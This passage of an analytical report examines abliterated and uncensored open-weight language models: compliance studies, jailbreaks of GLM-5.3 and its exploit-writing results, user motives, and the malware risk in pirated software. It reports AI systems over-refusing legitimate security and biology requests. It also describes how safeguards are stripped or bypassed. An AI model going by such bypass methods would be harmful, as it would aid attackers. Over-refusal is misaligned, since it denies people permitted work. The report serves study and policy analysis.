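10a Labs quotes 74.1% from the September 2025 preprint of the same research, which gave 18.8% for the unaltered models. The preprint and the journal version covered the same 20 altered models, but a DeepSeek model graded the answers for the preprint and GPT-5 graded them for the journal version. Sokhansanj made the change after grading 300 answers personally and comparing five AI judges against those grades. On whether a model had complied, GPT-5 agreed with Sokhansanj in 99.7% of cases and the DeepSeek judge in 89.0%. The journal version's 80.0% is therefore the better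 figure, although it rests on one person's idea of compliance.

The requests include one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people and another for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules forbid but which hardly counts as unsafe elsewhere. The average compliance rate therefore combines serious misuse with ordinary political speech. For requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones, which is more worrying than the overall average.

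Some uncensored models still refuse many requests. In the preprint's table, the most compliant one answered 96% of the requests and the least compliant answered 35%. An unaltered DeepSeek model answered 41%, so an "abliterated" model can refuse more often than an official one. These rates include vague answers. One altered coding model complied with 47% of the requests but fully answered only 31%.

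Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on 84 of the models that their program had classed as uncensored. They used 55 harmful prompts and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. The uncensored models answered 69.29% of the prompts, compared with 23.12% for 22 ordinary models. Gibberish would pass this test, so the researchers also had AI judges score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave the uncensored models an average of 4.24 and the ordinary ones 1.94. The uncensored models answered 89% of the prompts about malware but only 40% of those about adult content, which is odd because many of them are advertised by their makers for erotic role-play.

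Built-in safeguards do little to limit the supply of uncensored models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could bypass the safeguards on all of them by tampering with the models, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

The tests show that refusal is a small obstacle for someone willing to download a different model. They don't show that the substitution rate is 80%, because a model that complies fully but gives wrong answers isn't a working substitute. Neither Sokhansanj nor Lin and colleagues checked whether a phishing email would fool anyone or whether the malicious code would run.

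### What removing refusals costs

Sokhansanj writes that uncensored models perform about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks. That claim comes from earlier research, such as the work by Arditi and colleagues on suppressing the refusal signal. Sokhansanj's own experiment didn't include any ordinary tasks.

It did find some damage. About 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense, such as the same word over and over, and another 0.6% were errors. The unaltered models produced neither, but the comparison favors them because they refused most of the requests, and a short refusal is easier to write than a long answer.

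A 3.2% failure rate hardly matters in a chat, where the user can ask again, but it could matter a lot in a long automated task. If each step had an independent 3.2% chance of failing and the program couldn't recover, it would complete 50 steps only about 20% of the time. Real agents can often retry, so this example is pessimistic, but it shows why a chat test is a poor guide to how well an altered model would work as an agent.

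Repackaging a model by rounding its weights can make it less accurate, although Sokhansanj considers the result good enough for most purposes. Rounding doesn't bring the refusals back. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the compressed copies answered 68.11% of harmful prompts, compared with 71.90% for the models they came from. In Sokhansanj's preprint, a copy rounded to 5 bits ranked second out of all 25 models for compliance. The copies may still give worse answers than the originals, which these tests would not have shown.

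People choose a copy that fits their computer or that their software suggests, which is not necessarily the best one. Among the 52 websites in Lin and colleagues' survey, the most common uncensored model was MythoMax-L2-13b, which dates from 2023. Many newer models were available for free by 2025, when they collected their data. The site operators may have liked MythoMax's writing style or not bothered to replace it, so its popularity is not evidence that it was the most capable.

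The models in Sokhansanj's test were also larger than the ones most people seem to use. The selection favored large and recent models, and all 20 had at least 14 billion weights, while the most common size in the census is about 8 billion. Size made little difference to whether a model complied, but it could matter more for the quality of the answers.

### What download counts can't show

Hugging Face publishes download counts but not the number of people who made those downloads. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new machine, while a service like Venice.ai can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face also counts downloads by repository, and a repository may contain several versions of a model. Sokhansanj couldn't get a download count for 837 of the 8,608 repositories.

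Uncensored models are a small part of what people download from the hub. Those in that census had 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for a single official model of ordinary size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Lin and colleagues' download figures are harder to use. They report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which is misleading because only about 8% of the models had at least 10,000. They also report 25 models with more than a million downloads each, but most of the well-known models at the top of their list are official releases. Three Mistral models and four from the research group EleutherAI together account for about 72.6 million downloads, or around 40% of the total for all 11,598 models. Many of those downloads must have come from researchers and developers who wanted a standard model to build on, so they aren't evidence of demand for models with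 the refusals removed.

The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict on whether repackaged copies matter. 10a Labs thinks the copies are what make a published model usable. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that few people use them. That conclusion is shaky because Sokhansanj's program treated a repository as uncompressed whenever its labels didn't mention a level of compression, so it could have counted some very popular compressed models as uncompressed. The counts also leave out anyone who gets a model through Ollama.

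### GLM-5.3 and working cyberattacks

The typical model in the censuses is small enough to run on a home computer and much less capable than the best hosted models. The most capable open-weight models are much closer to the best hosted ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared that Chinese model with American ones when the model came out in June 2026. It found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a Claude model released four months earlier.

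Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. The company had trained it specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting them that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. In a study for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

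Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on a benchmark that requires building a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, for a known bug in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

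Even with a 12% success rate, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 72% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts on a difficult bug are likely to fail for the same reason. The attempts also require little human effort. Vonk describes how one Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

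Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a business interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but others have reached similar conclusions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at the research organization Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox using about $1,000 of computing. The model studied repairs that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. Those repairs point to the flaws, which helps explain why the attacks worked reliably when the success rate on Anthropic's benchmark was much lower.

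These experiments are much better evidence of danger than the compliance tests, because the researchers checked that the attacks worked. They also make uncensored copies look less important, because if simple techniques get past the official model's safeguards most of the time, an altered version saves an attacker some trouble but doesn't provide a new ability. The results can't be generalized to the thousands of small models on the hub, since even GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test.

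Causing actual harm still takes much more than a working exploit. Anthropic's targets existed only for the test. A criminal would also have to lure victims to the web page, avoid detection and turn the stolen files into money. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first.

GLM-5.2 could replace some of what criminals now pay for. A ransomware analyst told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that attackers could run the model themselves and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts without buying a criminal chatbot or a stolen key. Another expert in the same article said that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. He spoke in June, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

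## Who wants unrestricted models, and why

Because uncensored models mostly run on private computers, researchers have to infer users' motives from logs of hosted chatbots, forum posts and experiments. Software projects provide a little more evidence, but the largest group in the 10a Labs survey, at 37%, was general-purpose chatbots, which people could be using for anything. Fiction and role-play, much of it sexual, seem to make up a large part of the demand, but it is much less clear whether refusals cause that demand.

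### Fiction and role-play

The largest usage study comes from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. In mid-to-late 2025, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and programming for another 15–20%.

The researchers couldn't read any prompts. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of them, using only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The role-play category combines games, character dialogue and everything the classifier labeled as adult, so the 52% figure doesn't show how much was sexual. The figure also measures the amount of text, not the number of people. A chat program typically resends the whole conversation with each new message, so a story of 100 exchanges, each 200 tokens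 long, can use about a million tokens. A few heavy role-players could therefore account for more text than many people asking quick questions.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models because they have looser content filters, but they didn't test this. Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late in the year, which is consistent with their suggestion, but lower prices or better writing could also explain the drop. Sokhansanj found almost no uncensored models on OpenRouter, so most of this role-play probably ran on unaltered models.

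People ask ordinary chatbots for the same material. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied over 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection released with users' consent. More than a third involved fiction. Much of it came from heavy users, some of whom requested variations on one story for months. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) used a later release with 4.7 million conversations and a narrower definition of fiction. It classified 10.8% of prompts as story requests, and 43.5% of those were explicit, compared with 8.5% of all prompts.

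So refusals didn't create the wish for erotic stories, though they may affect where people go to get them. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who role-play with chatbots. These users complained far more often about too little sexual behavior from the chatbots than too much, and some traded advice on getting around the filters. They were still trying to get what they wanted from the same service, but people who had already left for an uncensored model would be less likely to post in those discussions.

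### Curiosity, cost and privacy

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. They collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and analyzed 134 heavily discussed posts and 2,270 comments. In the part about openness and adoption, they counted how often each theme came up:

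| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Tinkering and building things | 284 |
| Cost | 144 |
| Privacy | 129 |
| Role-play | 42 |
| Censorship | 34 |

One tinkerer had a model sort the morning's news by personal interest. Another wanted to understand the technology before it threatened programmers' jobs. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, while the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. But another calculated that a new laptop would have to run nonstop for six years to pay for itself.

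Privacy matters most to people who handle others' confidential information. A member who used models in therapy needed to keep patients' words off outside servers, so a hosted model would have been unsuitable even if it had answered every question. Nobody seems to have measured how many doctors or lawyers want a model that refuses less.

The table counts mentions, not people. A forum about running models at home will naturally attract tinkerers, and role-players may talk elsewhere. Still, even among people who had set up their own models, refusals were a fairly minor topic.

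Forum members also made the economic argument themselves, predicting that a black market with less secure channels would appear if Hugging Face and GitHub stopped offering open models. One pointed out that trusting files from those sites is different from trusting "a random torrent".

### Work that looks dangerous

The clearest case of someone switching models after a refusal comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems, leaving its staff with a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. SANS, which trains security professionals, cited the case as an example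 of when a local model makes more sense.

Hugging Face did switch models, but it did so safely, because it used the official open-weight model and didn't need an uncensored copy or a dubious seller. It also wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Less experienced defenders have had the same problem. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 34.3% of those about analyzing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points).

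Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they had permission, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Those students might have been asking about more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues tried the same tasks again without the statements about permission, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers make them too.

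These rates include vague answers, and the researchers detected refusals mainly by searching for typical phrases, which can be inaccurate. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini by phrase search, but 20.9% by assessing the full answers. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase search gave too low a rate, 7.0% compared with 11.5% by assessment.

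The same study measured how often recent models refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. These models do so well on the older tests that those tests are no longer very informative. On a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, and a separate program that screens requests blocked another 17.4%. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The screening program caused about three-quarters of these failures, and Anthropic could loosen it without retraining the model.

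Biologists may have more reason to complain. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts, and three refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it wasn't sorting them well by risk. A biologist whose legitimate requests are refused has a good reason to look for another model, but nobody has followed a group of biologists to see whether they do.

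### The argument about censorship

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the abliteration tool Heretic, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that his tool turns a model into "an answering machine". Speaking to NPR, he compared AI to a search engine and objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. He argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever".

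The way models refuse may add to this resentment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and only 6% cited a policy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Someone told that a request is wrong, when it only breaks a company's rule, may well feel lectured. Critics on r/LocalLLaMA called the filters "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife.

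Some of the complaints are about politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in the six official UN languages, and found that the information withheld varied by model, language and region. This gives people a reason to want a choice of models, though another official model might satisfy them as well as an uncensored one. The number of people who switch for political reasons is unknown.

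Andrew Arditi, whose research with colleagues made abliteration possible, is less certain than Weidmann. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called the supply of unrestricted models on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned that anyone can now get nearly the best capabilities "regardless of intent". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks he warns about, but he may still be right.

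Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research center NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and that this could push a lonely person further. Such praise is hard to reconcile with Weidmann's idea of an answering machine, because a search engine doesn't encourage its users. Abliteration suppresses refusals but may leave the friendly, encouraging manner that developers train into chatbots.

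Weidmann and Woodward disagree mostly about people who want to do harm but couldn't or wouldn't alter a model themselves. There is little evidence on how many such people exist. In one case described by NPR, a user of a cybercrime forum wanted to get past a model's safeguards after it refused to help him make scam calls. Another user recommended Heretic, but NPR doesn't report whether the first user got it working. Criminals also have good reason to avoid surveys and published logs, so their near-absence from the usage data doesn't mean there are few of them.

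### Do refusals cause the demand?

Experiments confirm that people dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated 18 exchanges with an AI system. They were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognized the wrong answers as less accurate. Those refusals were admissions that the system couldn't answer, and people may be more or less annoyed when told that it won't.

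*Let Them Down Easy!* tested how people react to safety refusals. Flat refusals got the worst reactions, and partial answers got the mildest of any response short of full compliance. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its answer, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. But these ratings are weak evidence about whether people would switch models, which takes more effort than rating an answer.

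There is better evidence that refusals make people leave. This is hard to measure because people who ask for risky things may behave differently anyway. Chatbots' answers vary randomly, so a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to get around much of the problem. For example, two people sent the model Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who carried on.

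Kireyev used 354,127 conversations with 15 models, comparing near-identical prompts like these and adjusting statistically for the content of the other prompts. People using one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for a version from January 2024. The drop also varied by user group. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample made up entirely of risky prompts.

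Many people who are refused first try the same chatbot again. Most of those who stayed hadn't accepted the refusal. Of the follow-up messages that contained any text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried a jailbreak or some other form of pressure. When the chatbot had answered, only 6.5% of follow-ups tried a jailbreak or other pressure.

This is the strongest evidence that refusals change what users do, but it doesn't measure how many switch to uncensored models. "Leaving" here means not sending another message in that conversation. The person might have opened a new chat, searched the web, given up, or downloaded an uncensored model. Some who stayed might also switch later, so the number who switch could be lower or higher than the number who left. The logs also date from 2023 to 2025 and come from research sites that attract enthusiasts, who probably know more about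 the alternatives than most people.

The evidence that people actually switch consists mainly of single cases such as Hugging Face's. Forum studies can't measure how often people switch after a refusal, because they sample people who have already moved to open-weight models and leave out those who were refused and didn't switch. Asking forum members why they moved doesn't help much either, since someone who moved for the price may later complain about censorship too.

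A proper test would have to follow people from one service to another. A company could have its models answer harmless prompts they now refuse, but only for a randomly chosen group of users. With users' consent, researchers would then record which other AI services and models each group used over several months. They would leave out dangerous requests, which nobody should answer for the sake of an experiment. The difference between the groups would show how much over-refusal drives people to other services.

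An experiment to test whether refusals push people to uncensored models would need a lot of participants. Suppose that 0.5% of users who get answers start using an uncensored model within the test period, and that refusals raise this to 0.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 86,000 people in each group. An AI company has that many users, but a university lab would struggle to recruit them. A cheaper option is to wait until a company relaxes its rules on adult content in some countries before others, and compare how the use of uncensored models changes in each.

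## What malware tests of pirated software show

People who switch from an official AI service to an unofficial one may run a higher risk of malware, but there is little data on how much higher. Pirated software is the closest comparison that researchers have studied for years. They have bought it in shops, downloaded it, and recorded what happens on the computers of people who visit pirate sites. The most alarming figures come from the shops, where more than half of the computers on sale had malware.

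### Buying computers from small shops

In 2014, the market research firm IDC and the National University of Singapore tested 203 new computers that sellers in 11 countries had loaded with pirated software. According to Microsoft's *New research forecasts the staggering cost of cybercrime* (2014), 61% of the computers had dangerous malware. Microsoft released the results as part of a campaign to warn people against pirated software.

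*Malware in Pirated Software* (Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues, 2016) describes what is almost certainly the same test, although it reports 194 computers. The researchers hired contractors to pose as walk-in customers at small computer shops and market stalls. The contractors never asked for pirated software, but sellers often included it to close the sale. The researchers then copied each hard disk and scanned the copies with five antivirus programs.

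Kumar and colleagues give an overall infection rate of 63%, but their country rates imply about 118 infected computers out of 194, or 61%. The country rates ranged from 31% in the United States to 100% in Mexico. They warn against treating any of these rates as typical of a country, because the Mexican sample was only 11 computers and no country supplied more than 20.

The university then ran a larger test commissioned by Microsoft. Microsoft's *Cybercriminals exploit pirated software to fuel malware infections in Asia Pacific* (2017) reported malware on 92% of 90 new computers and 61% of 165 discs from eight Asian countries. The researchers also downloaded 203 pirated programs, of which 34% came with malware and 31% never finished installing.

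Iqbal, Aman and colleagues (2024) scanned about 750 pirated programs with seven antivirus engines for *Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries*. Of these programs, 230 came from the drives of 90 new computers, 220 from 165 discs and 300 from downloads. They report infection rates of 96% for the drives, 117% for the discs and 26% for the downloads.

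### How a rate can exceed 100%

These percentages count pieces of malware, not infected programs. Iqbal and colleagues divided each engine's detections by the number of programs, then averaged the results for the seven engines. They counted each distinct piece of malware once per drive, even if an engine found it in ten files.

Suppose six of ten programs are clean and the other four contain three pieces of malware each. That makes 12 detections for ten programs, a rate of 120%, even though most of them are clean.

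| Source | 2017 study: share with malware | 2024 paper: detections per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| New computers | 92% of 90 computers | 96 |
| Discs | 61% of 165 discs | 117 |
| Downloads | 34% of 203 downloads | 26 |

Iqbal and colleagues misread one of these numbers when they put the probability of getting malware with a new computer "as high as 96%". The number is a count of detections per program, so it doesn't show how many computers were infected. Each drive held about 2.6 pirated programs, so the average engine found roughly 2.5 pieces of malware per computer, but these could have been on nearly all of the computers or concentrated on some of them. The 79% they give as an overall infection rate is also an average number of detections per program, not the share of programs that were infected.

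The engines' results varied widely, from 30 detections per 100 programs to 132. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because the researchers couldn't independently check all of the millions of files on the drives and discs. Engines also differ in what they flag. On the hard drives, one engine found about half as much adware (software that forces advertisements on the user) as another, but three times as many Trojans (malicious programs disguised as useful ones).

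Iqbal and colleagues tested these differences between engines and found none that were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the engines don't differ. Their results are consistent with a test that used only four numbers per engine, one for each type of malware. With so few numbers, a difference would be significant only if every number for one engine were higher than every number for the other.

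### The same discs twice

The 2017 and 2024 results almost certainly come from the same discs and computers, rather than from two independent tests. Both studies tested 90 computers and 165 discs from the same eight countries with the same seven antivirus engines. Biplab Sikdar led the 2017 study and co-wrote the 2024 paper. A Microsoft article about the 2017 study quotes a student, Ramkumar Rajendran, who appears to be another co-author of the 2024 paper under a slightly different spelling. Iqbal and colleagues rule out any overlap with the computers that Kumar and colleagues tested, but they don't mention the 2017 study.

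So the three reports describe only two rounds of shop purchases. In the 2024 paper, only the 300 downloads are new. The researchers collected them in the third quarter of 2022, but their contractors had bought the discs and computers in late 2015 and early 2016.

Microsoft wrote that the researchers made those purchases from vendors known to sell pirated software, but Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they chose the sellers at random. If the sellers were known pirates, the results would be weaker evidence of the risk of buying from an ordinary small shop.

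Iqbal and colleagues take the low rate for downloads as a sign that pirate sites are trying to keep malware out. But the discs were six or seven years older than the downloads, so the difference might have more to do with date than source. The researchers also picked popular, widely shared downloads, in which other users would have had more chance to notice malware. The downloads are therefore a fairly good sample of what people install, but they don't show that pirated downloads in general are cleaner than discs.

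The 2017 figure of 34% is the share of downloads with malware, while the 2022 figure of 26% is the average number of pieces of malware an engine found per 100 downloads, so the lower figure doesn't show that downloads became safer.

### When antivirus flags the crack itself

Pirated copies of Windows and Microsoft Office usually need a separate tool to make them run as if they were licensed. Antivirus programs often flag these activation tools even when the tools do nothing else. Iqbal and colleagues call one such tool, AutoKMS, benign if it comes from a trusted source, although a copy from elsewhere may contain real malware.

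This could have inflated the shop results. Of the 177 strains of malware that Kumar and colleagues found, 60 were Trojans and 55 were "hacktools", the category that includes AutoKMS. They took the hacktools as a sign that organized criminals were collecting passwords and card numbers, but some may have been ordinary tools the shop had used to activate the pirated Windows. The paper doesn't list the strains found on each computer, so the 61% can't be recalculated without the hacktools.

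The number of antivirus products that must flag a file before it counts as malware can matter even more. In *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, Telang checked files from home computers with a service that combines more than 50 antivirus products. When he ignored files that fewer than 30% of the products flagged, he found about 1.5 malware files per person. Including those files raised the number to about 18.

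Research without industry money has also found high rates. UC San Diego summarizes an academic study by Kammerstetter, Platzer and Wondracek, who scanned cracks and key generators (tools that remove copy protection or produce fake license keys) with 43 antivirus scanners and found malware in about half. The university also says that over half of all pirated files are infected, but this doesn't follow from the study, because antivirus programs flag files like cracks and key generators by default.

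Still, not every flagged activation tool is a false alarm. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026) sorted 53,896 infostealer infections from the summer of 2025 by the product victims thought they were downloading. KMS activation tools were the most common, with 3,049 victims. A person who assumes antivirus warnings about these tools are always false may be right several times and then have their passwords stolen.

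### The missing comparison

None of the shop tests included a matching set of computers with licensed software, so it is hard to say how many of the detections were due to the pirated software, careless shops, or false positives from antivirus engines.

Legal downloads can also contain malware. Iqbal and colleagues cite an earlier study that found malware in 30% of free software samples from public download sites, about the same as the rates for pirated downloads. The studies used different methods, so this doesn't show that piracy is harmless, but some of the danger may come from running installers from unfamiliar websites, whether or not the software is pirated.

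Two studies of phone apps directly compared official and cracked versions. *Are cracked applications really free?* (2019) measured the permissions requested, processor and memory use, and open network ports for both versions of 25 Android apps. It found noticeable differences in processor and memory use, but a cracked app that uses more memory isn't necessarily malicious, and 25 apps is a small sample.

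*Beyond Google Play* (2018) is closer to the AI case because the app users it covers didn't choose unofficial sources to save money. Google's services have been restricted in China since late 2010, so hundreds of millions of people there get Android apps from other stores, most of which have nothing to do with piracy. The study compared more than 6.2 million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese stores. It found malicious apps in Google Play too, but over 84% of the potentially malicious ones there were later removed.

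Industry reports have tried to fill the gap by comparing countries. *Unlicensed Software and Cybersecurity Threats* (Gantz, Soper and colleagues, 2015), sponsored by the software trade group BSA, found more malware in countries with more unlicensed software. *Causes and Costs of Security Threats from Pirated Software in Europe 2017* (IDC, 2017), sponsored by Microsoft, put the correlation at 0.77 across 102 countries. IDC concedes that correlation doesn't prove causation, then adds that "the research supporting this report does prove it."

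IDC gives infection rates of 61%, 36% and 20% for different sources of pirated software. The 61% matches the 2014 test of new computers. The other two match a 2013 IDC study for Microsoft. TechCentral.ie's *Pirated software a shortcut to malware and worse* reports that 36% of that study's tests of online sources led to malware, and that about one in five pirated DVDs contained it. These tests show that pirated software often comes with something an antivirus program will flag. They don't prove that piracy causes the differences in malware between countries, since places with a lot of piracy may also have older computers and less money for security.

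IDC's own survey suggests another explanation for part of the correlation. Some respondents said they skipped security updates because they were afraid of being caught with pirated software. If so, even a pirated copy that came without malware could lead to an infection, because its owner doesn't install the updates that fix its security flaws.

### Following the same people for a year

In 2016, Telang used software on the home computers of 253 people to record the sites they visited, the files they downloaded and the malware on their disks. He had recruited them by telephone in Pittsburgh and paid them $10 a month to keep the software running. He used lists of copyright-infringing sites to calculate how long each person spent on them each month.

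The 174 people who had visited an infringing site had an average of 1.5 malware files, compared with 1.4 for the 79 who never had. But the visitors were younger, spent more than three times as long online, and differed in many other ways, so this simple comparison reveals little about the effect of visiting such sites.

Telang therefore compared each person with the same person in other months. In simplified form, his model is:

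malware files = aᵢ + dₜ + b × ln(minutes on infringing sites) + other activities

Each person has a constant, aᵢ, which accounts for anything about them that stays the same, such as a general tendency to click on things. The term dₜ accounts for anything that affects everyone in a given month, such as a wave of malware. The other activities include total time online and time on shopping, gambling and adult sites. With these controlled for, b measures whether a person picks up more malware in months when they spend more time on infringing sites.

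Telang estimated b at 0.054. With natural logarithms, which his variable names indicate, doubling the time on infringing sites adds 0.054 × ln 2, or about 0.037 malware files a month. That is 16% of the average of 0.24. Telang's own figures, about 0.05 files and 20%, are a little too high. His other model, designed for counts with many zeros, gives an increase of 2^0.189 − 1, or 14%.

The effect is small in absolute terms because most people picked up no malware in most months. An increase of 0.037 files a month is one extra file about every 27 months. A malware file on a disk may never have run, so finding one doesn't show that a password was stolen. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Piracy and Malware*, Michael Smith describes the result as a 20% rise in malware "processes running", but the study counted files.

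The 20% figure describes a doubling of visits, so it isn't the best one for estimating the effect of a restriction. A user driven from an official service to an unofficial one goes from no visits to some. In an appendix, Telang makes a closer comparison, between months with any visit to an infringing site and months with none. Months with a visit had about 0.26 more malware files, or roughly one extra file for every four such months. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 0.5.

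Even this design can't establish cause and effect. A person who looks for free films in a given month may also take other risks that month, and some malware sends the browser to dubious sites by itself. When Telang excluded adware, the evidence in his main model weakened and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The infringing sites he tracked also weren't specifically sites for cracked programs, so his results may understate the danger of running a crack.

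He also found no sign that people who spent more time on infringing sites were more likely to have antivirus software. This agrees with Moshirnia's view that pirates don't weigh the risks very carefully. The US National Security Agency funded the study, with support from a Carnegie Mellon group on digital entertainment that Smith co-directs.

### Infostealers in cracked software

Newer research examines screenshots from victims' computers. Some infostealers take one at or soon after infection, and criminals circulate it with the stolen passwords. For *LLM-Based Identification of Infostealer Infection Vectors from Screenshots*, Ruellan, Clay and Ascoli (2025) had an AI model examine 1,000 of these images. One shows a YouTube video offering a cracked antivirus program. The video's description tells viewers to turn off their existing antivirus first, and a window beside it shows that the license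 key didn't work.

Some downloads advertised as pirated software don't contain the promised program. Sophos' *Fake pirated software sites serve up malware droppers as a service* describes a network of websites that advertised cracked programs in 2021 but supplied bundles of malware, including infostealers and ransomware. In other cases, the malware comes with a cracked program. Gen Digital's *Crackonosh* describes malware distributed this way that disabled popular antivirus programs. The company discovered it when customers complained that their antivirus had disappeared.

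Finding an infected "crack" takes little effort. *Lumma Stealer infection with Sectop RAT (ArechClient2)*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes how a researcher searched for cracked versions of popular software, followed one of the results and got Lumma Stealer, a common infostealer he often finds this way.

In *How Gamers Became Cybercrime's Favorite Target*, Ruellan (2025) takes a broader look at the same 53,896 infections as in her 2026 paper. Files presented as cracks accounted for 17.65% of them, and tools for bypassing activation for another 9.84%. Gaming files accounted for 41.47%, but many of those were cheats and add-ons rather than pirated games. Ruellan identified the bait mostly from names and descriptions, so the figure for cracks excludes pirated files that weren't labeled as cracks. She works for Flare, which sells a service that monitors for stolen passwords.

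These figures show that criminals infect people through cracked software, which the shop tests couldn't establish. They don't show how risky it is to download a crack, because everyone in the data was infected. Suppose 1,000 people in a city get an infostealer in one month, 177 of them from a crack. The risk to each person who downloaded a crack that month would be about 0.9% if 20,000 people did so, but about 0.09% if 200,000 did.

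The risk also changes from week to week. In Ruellan's 2026 paper, campaigns that used fake or cracked software reached over 60% of their victims within the first ten days. A researcher who samples downloads once a year could easily miss most of these campaigns, or happen to sample during a bad week. Distribution has also changed since pirated DVDs. *DarkGram* (2024) studied 124 Telegram channels devoted to pirated software and found that most posts attached the file, so users didn't have to visit a website.

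### How well the comparison fits AI

Cracked clients are much like pirated programs, because in both cases the user runs a stranger's program to get paid features for free. Someone who has spread infostealers through fake copies of Photoshop could spread them through fake cracked clients by changing little more than the name and icon.

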